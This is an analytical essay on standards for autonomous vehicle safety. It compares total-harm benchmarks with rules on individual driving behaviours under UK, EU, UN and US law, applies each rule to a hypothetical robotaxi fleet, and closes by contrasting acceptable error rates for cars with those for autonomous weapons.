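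The condition on risk transfer is also hard to test. If human drivers injured one road worker every 200 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 600 million miles without injuring one to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers for each of ten groups, and a regulator tests each group with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Regulators would do better to treat repeated dangerous behavior as a warning than to wait until there are enough injuries for a conclusive test.

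### Whether extra conditions cost lives

The main objection is that these conditions could delay a system that saves lives. At its current mileage, Waymo's fleet has about 12 fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers would have over the same distance. Holding back a fleet of that size for six months would therefore lead to about 320 more injury crashes. In the earlier example, a ban on raising road workers' risk could keep the cars off freeways, which would prevent 20 injuries to workers each year but lead to 170 injuries to other people.

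Koopman and Widen reply that nobody can measure a reduction in deaths in the first years of deployment, so the number of lives a company promises to save is partly a guess. This argument holds up well for a new company with a few million miles of driving, but it is weaker for Waymo, whose reduction in injuries is well established.

They also expect people to react badly to a pattern of harm that a company could have prevented at a reasonable cost, even if total harm falls. Koopman accepts that meeting every condition may save somewhat fewer lives at first, but thinks that public acceptance will begin with meeting them. The closure of Cruise makes this prediction plausible, but a prediction about the public does not show that a regulator would be right to accept 170 injuries in order to prevent 20.

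Koopman's more persuasive reply is that each condition sets a threshold short of perfection. Once a car has met them all, he sees no reason to hold it back for further improvement. The conditions may also allow a lower overall threshold than he would otherwise want. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman (2023) said that driverless cars should be 100 times better than human drivers. He wanted a factor of ten to cover uncertainty about their performance and another factor of ten because they might shift risk between groups. A regulator who checks directly for shifted risk has less need for the second factor.

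Companies do not need to prove everything before deployment. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) considers a developer that has collected 100 million miles of road data and driven 10 million test miles. A danger that appears on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the data and a 90% chance of being absent from the tests. Many such dangers could therefore surface only after deployment.

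Koopman and Wagner would allow deployment if the evidence gives a reasonable expectation of safety, even with wide margins of error. In return, the company must investigate near misses and correct their causes without waiting for crashes. They think this could put cars on the road sooner than traditional safety methods would. The approach depends on the company acting on what it learns, so the company must treat each entry into a closed lane as a warning and respond to it, even if nobody was hurt.

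### The law in the UK and the EU

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses both overall safety and individual driving behaviors. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. To be authorized as self-driving, a vehicle must also have an acceptably low risk of committing traffic offenses. In 2025 the government said it expected the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

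The phrase "careful and competent" resembles the test for careless driving in British criminal law, and it excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who are part of Waymo's human benchmark. Koopman's 2023 slides attribute 28% of American fatal crashes to alcohol, 26% to speeding, 9% to distraction and 2% to drowsiness. Some crashes have more than one of these causes, so together they account for at most 65%. If careful drivers had 65% fewer injury crashes than average, a fleet with 82% fewer than average would have about half as many as careful drivers (18 / 35). This estimate is rough because the causes of deaths and injuries differ, but it suggests Waymo's total could meet the stricter standard.

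The law commissions whose 2022 report led to the Act also recommended against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. The Act's two aims do not include this recommendation, but ministers could add it to the principles.

In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Burton and McDermid write that approval combines tests in fixed scenarios, an assessment of the maker's safety concept, checks on its simulation software, and reporting once the vehicles are in use. The vehicles must also obey local traffic rules and recognize the limits of their operational design domain.

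The regulation suggests an overall limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Burton and McDermid describe this as a limit on hazardous events, which would be much stricter. Makers can use another measure if they can show that there is no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. At an average of 20 miles per hour, the suggested limit is one death per 200 million miles, about half the American rate. A maker would have to drive 600 million miles without a death to demonstrate this on the road, so it has to rely mainly on simulation and other indirect evidence before approval.

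### The UN rules

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted a Global Technical Regulation on automated driving (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Countries that vote for such a regulation must consider adopting it into their own law, but it does not bind carmakers directly.

The forum also approved a parallel UN Regulation for countries that inspect and approve vehicles before sale. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, but this regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from July 30, 2026 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

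These rules also cover both total risk and the system's behavior. The maker must show that its system is free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The maker must also have an audited safety management system, record data, and report on how its vehicles perform in use.

The central evidence is a safety case, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the drafters relied more on safety cases, company procedures and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. This approach suits systems that will meet situations nobody listed in advance, but it depends heavily on how well regulators check the manufacturer's argument.

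Makers also have some freedom in choosing the human baseline. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which makers would explain how they applied the "competent and careful" standard. They could compare the car with a simulated reference driver or assess its behavior directly, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Waymo's experience with simulated drivers suggests this choice could determine whether a crash counts as preventable.

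### Recalls and permits in the United States

American carmakers certify their own new models as meeting federal standards, without government approval before sale. NHTSA can order a recall afterwards if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal use. The number must be more than trivial, but NHTSA need not show that the whole vehicle is more dangerous than others.

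Federal recall law applies to individual driving behaviors. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA has not historically considered whether a vehicle causes more or less harm overall. This is why Waymo could have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still have to recall its cars over how they drove around school buses, on flooded roads and in work zones. For the same reason, recalls work poorly against a fleet that drives slightly worse than people in every situation.

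States decide whether and where driverless cars may operate. California requires permits for testing and deployment, and its DMV can suspend or restrict them. A company's safety case can include evidence about total harm, but the November 2026 freeway order responded to a particular behavior. Arizona requires much less. A company mainly has to certify that its cars can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if they fail.

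### One fleet under each rule

Suppose a fleet of autonomous cars has 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers and about half as many as careful drivers. It drives 200 million miles a year in an area with ten million residents and causes one death a year, where human drivers would cause about two. Its cars have driven into closed freeway work zones on several days, even after a software repair, but have not yet hit a worker. The company could keep the cars off freeways at a modest cost.

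The legal results in the table are predictions based on the wording of each law, except that California has already restricted a fleet much like this one.

| Rule or law | What it judges | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARP | Each risk and the cost of reducing it | Restrict | The company has an affordable way to reduce the risk. |
| At least as good as the existing system | Total | Permit | Total harm is lower than with human drivers. |
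| MEM | Added risk of death per person | Permit | The added risk is 1 in 10 million a year, a hundredth of the limit. |
| Positive risk balance alone | Total | Permit | Total harm falls. |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Each hazard | Restrict | The hazard is known and has a remedy. |
| Koopman and Widen's conditions | Both | Stop, unless a restriction ends the violations | The driving would be negligent for a human. |
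| UK Act, once fully in force | Both | Restrict | The total passes, but a careful and competent driver would not keep entering closed lanes. |
| EU regulation | Both | Restrict | The cars break traffic rules on freeways. |
| UN Regulation, if it takes effect | Both | Restrict | The maker could not defend freeway driving in its safety case. |
| US federal recall law | Single behaviors | Permit, with a compulsory repair | The repeated failure is a defect. |
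| California permits | Mostly single behaviors | Restrict | The DMV can bar the cars from freeways. |

Whether ALARP supports the restriction depends on how passengers would travel instead. If most of them switched to human-driven cars on the same freeways, the restriction could cause more injuries than it prevented. An engineer who counted those injuries might let the cars stay on freeways during a short repair. The case for leaving them there is weaker here because the company has already tried one repair that failed.

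The three rules that permit the fleet would still permit it if it injured 30 road workers a year instead of 10, as long as total harm stayed low enough, so none of them is sufficient on its own. Looking only at single behaviors would also be a mistake, because it could lead a regulator to ban the fleet everywhere and cause hundreds of injuries. The most defensible approach is to require lower total harm and also restrict the cars wherever they keep making a dangerous mistake that a careful driver would avoid.

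A restriction is easy here because the failures happen on one type of road. Failures around school buses are harder to contain because the buses use ordinary streets.

### Why the same rate would not be acceptable for weapons

An error rate that is acceptable for driverless cars can't be used as the standard for autonomous weapons. Driverless cars replace trips that people would mostly have made anyway, and every injury is a harm to be avoided, so a regulator can compare their injuries per mile with those of human drivers. A weapon is meant to harm some people, and the error that matters is hitting someone who is not a lawful target. Armies rarely have reliable figures for how often soldiers make that error or rightly hold their fire, so there is no good human baseline. A weapon that puts fewer soldiers at risk may also lead to more attacks. If it halved the error rate per attack but tripled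 the number of attacks, wrongful deaths would rise by half. The law of war applies to each attack separately, so a low average error rate does not excuse firing on civilians. Pedestrians in San Francisco never individually consented to robotaxis, but most of them are safer as a result, and they can vote for officials who regulate the cars. Civilians in a war zone usually have no say over an enemy's weapons and may gain nothing from the attack, so a lower average error rate gives them much less reason to accept the risk.
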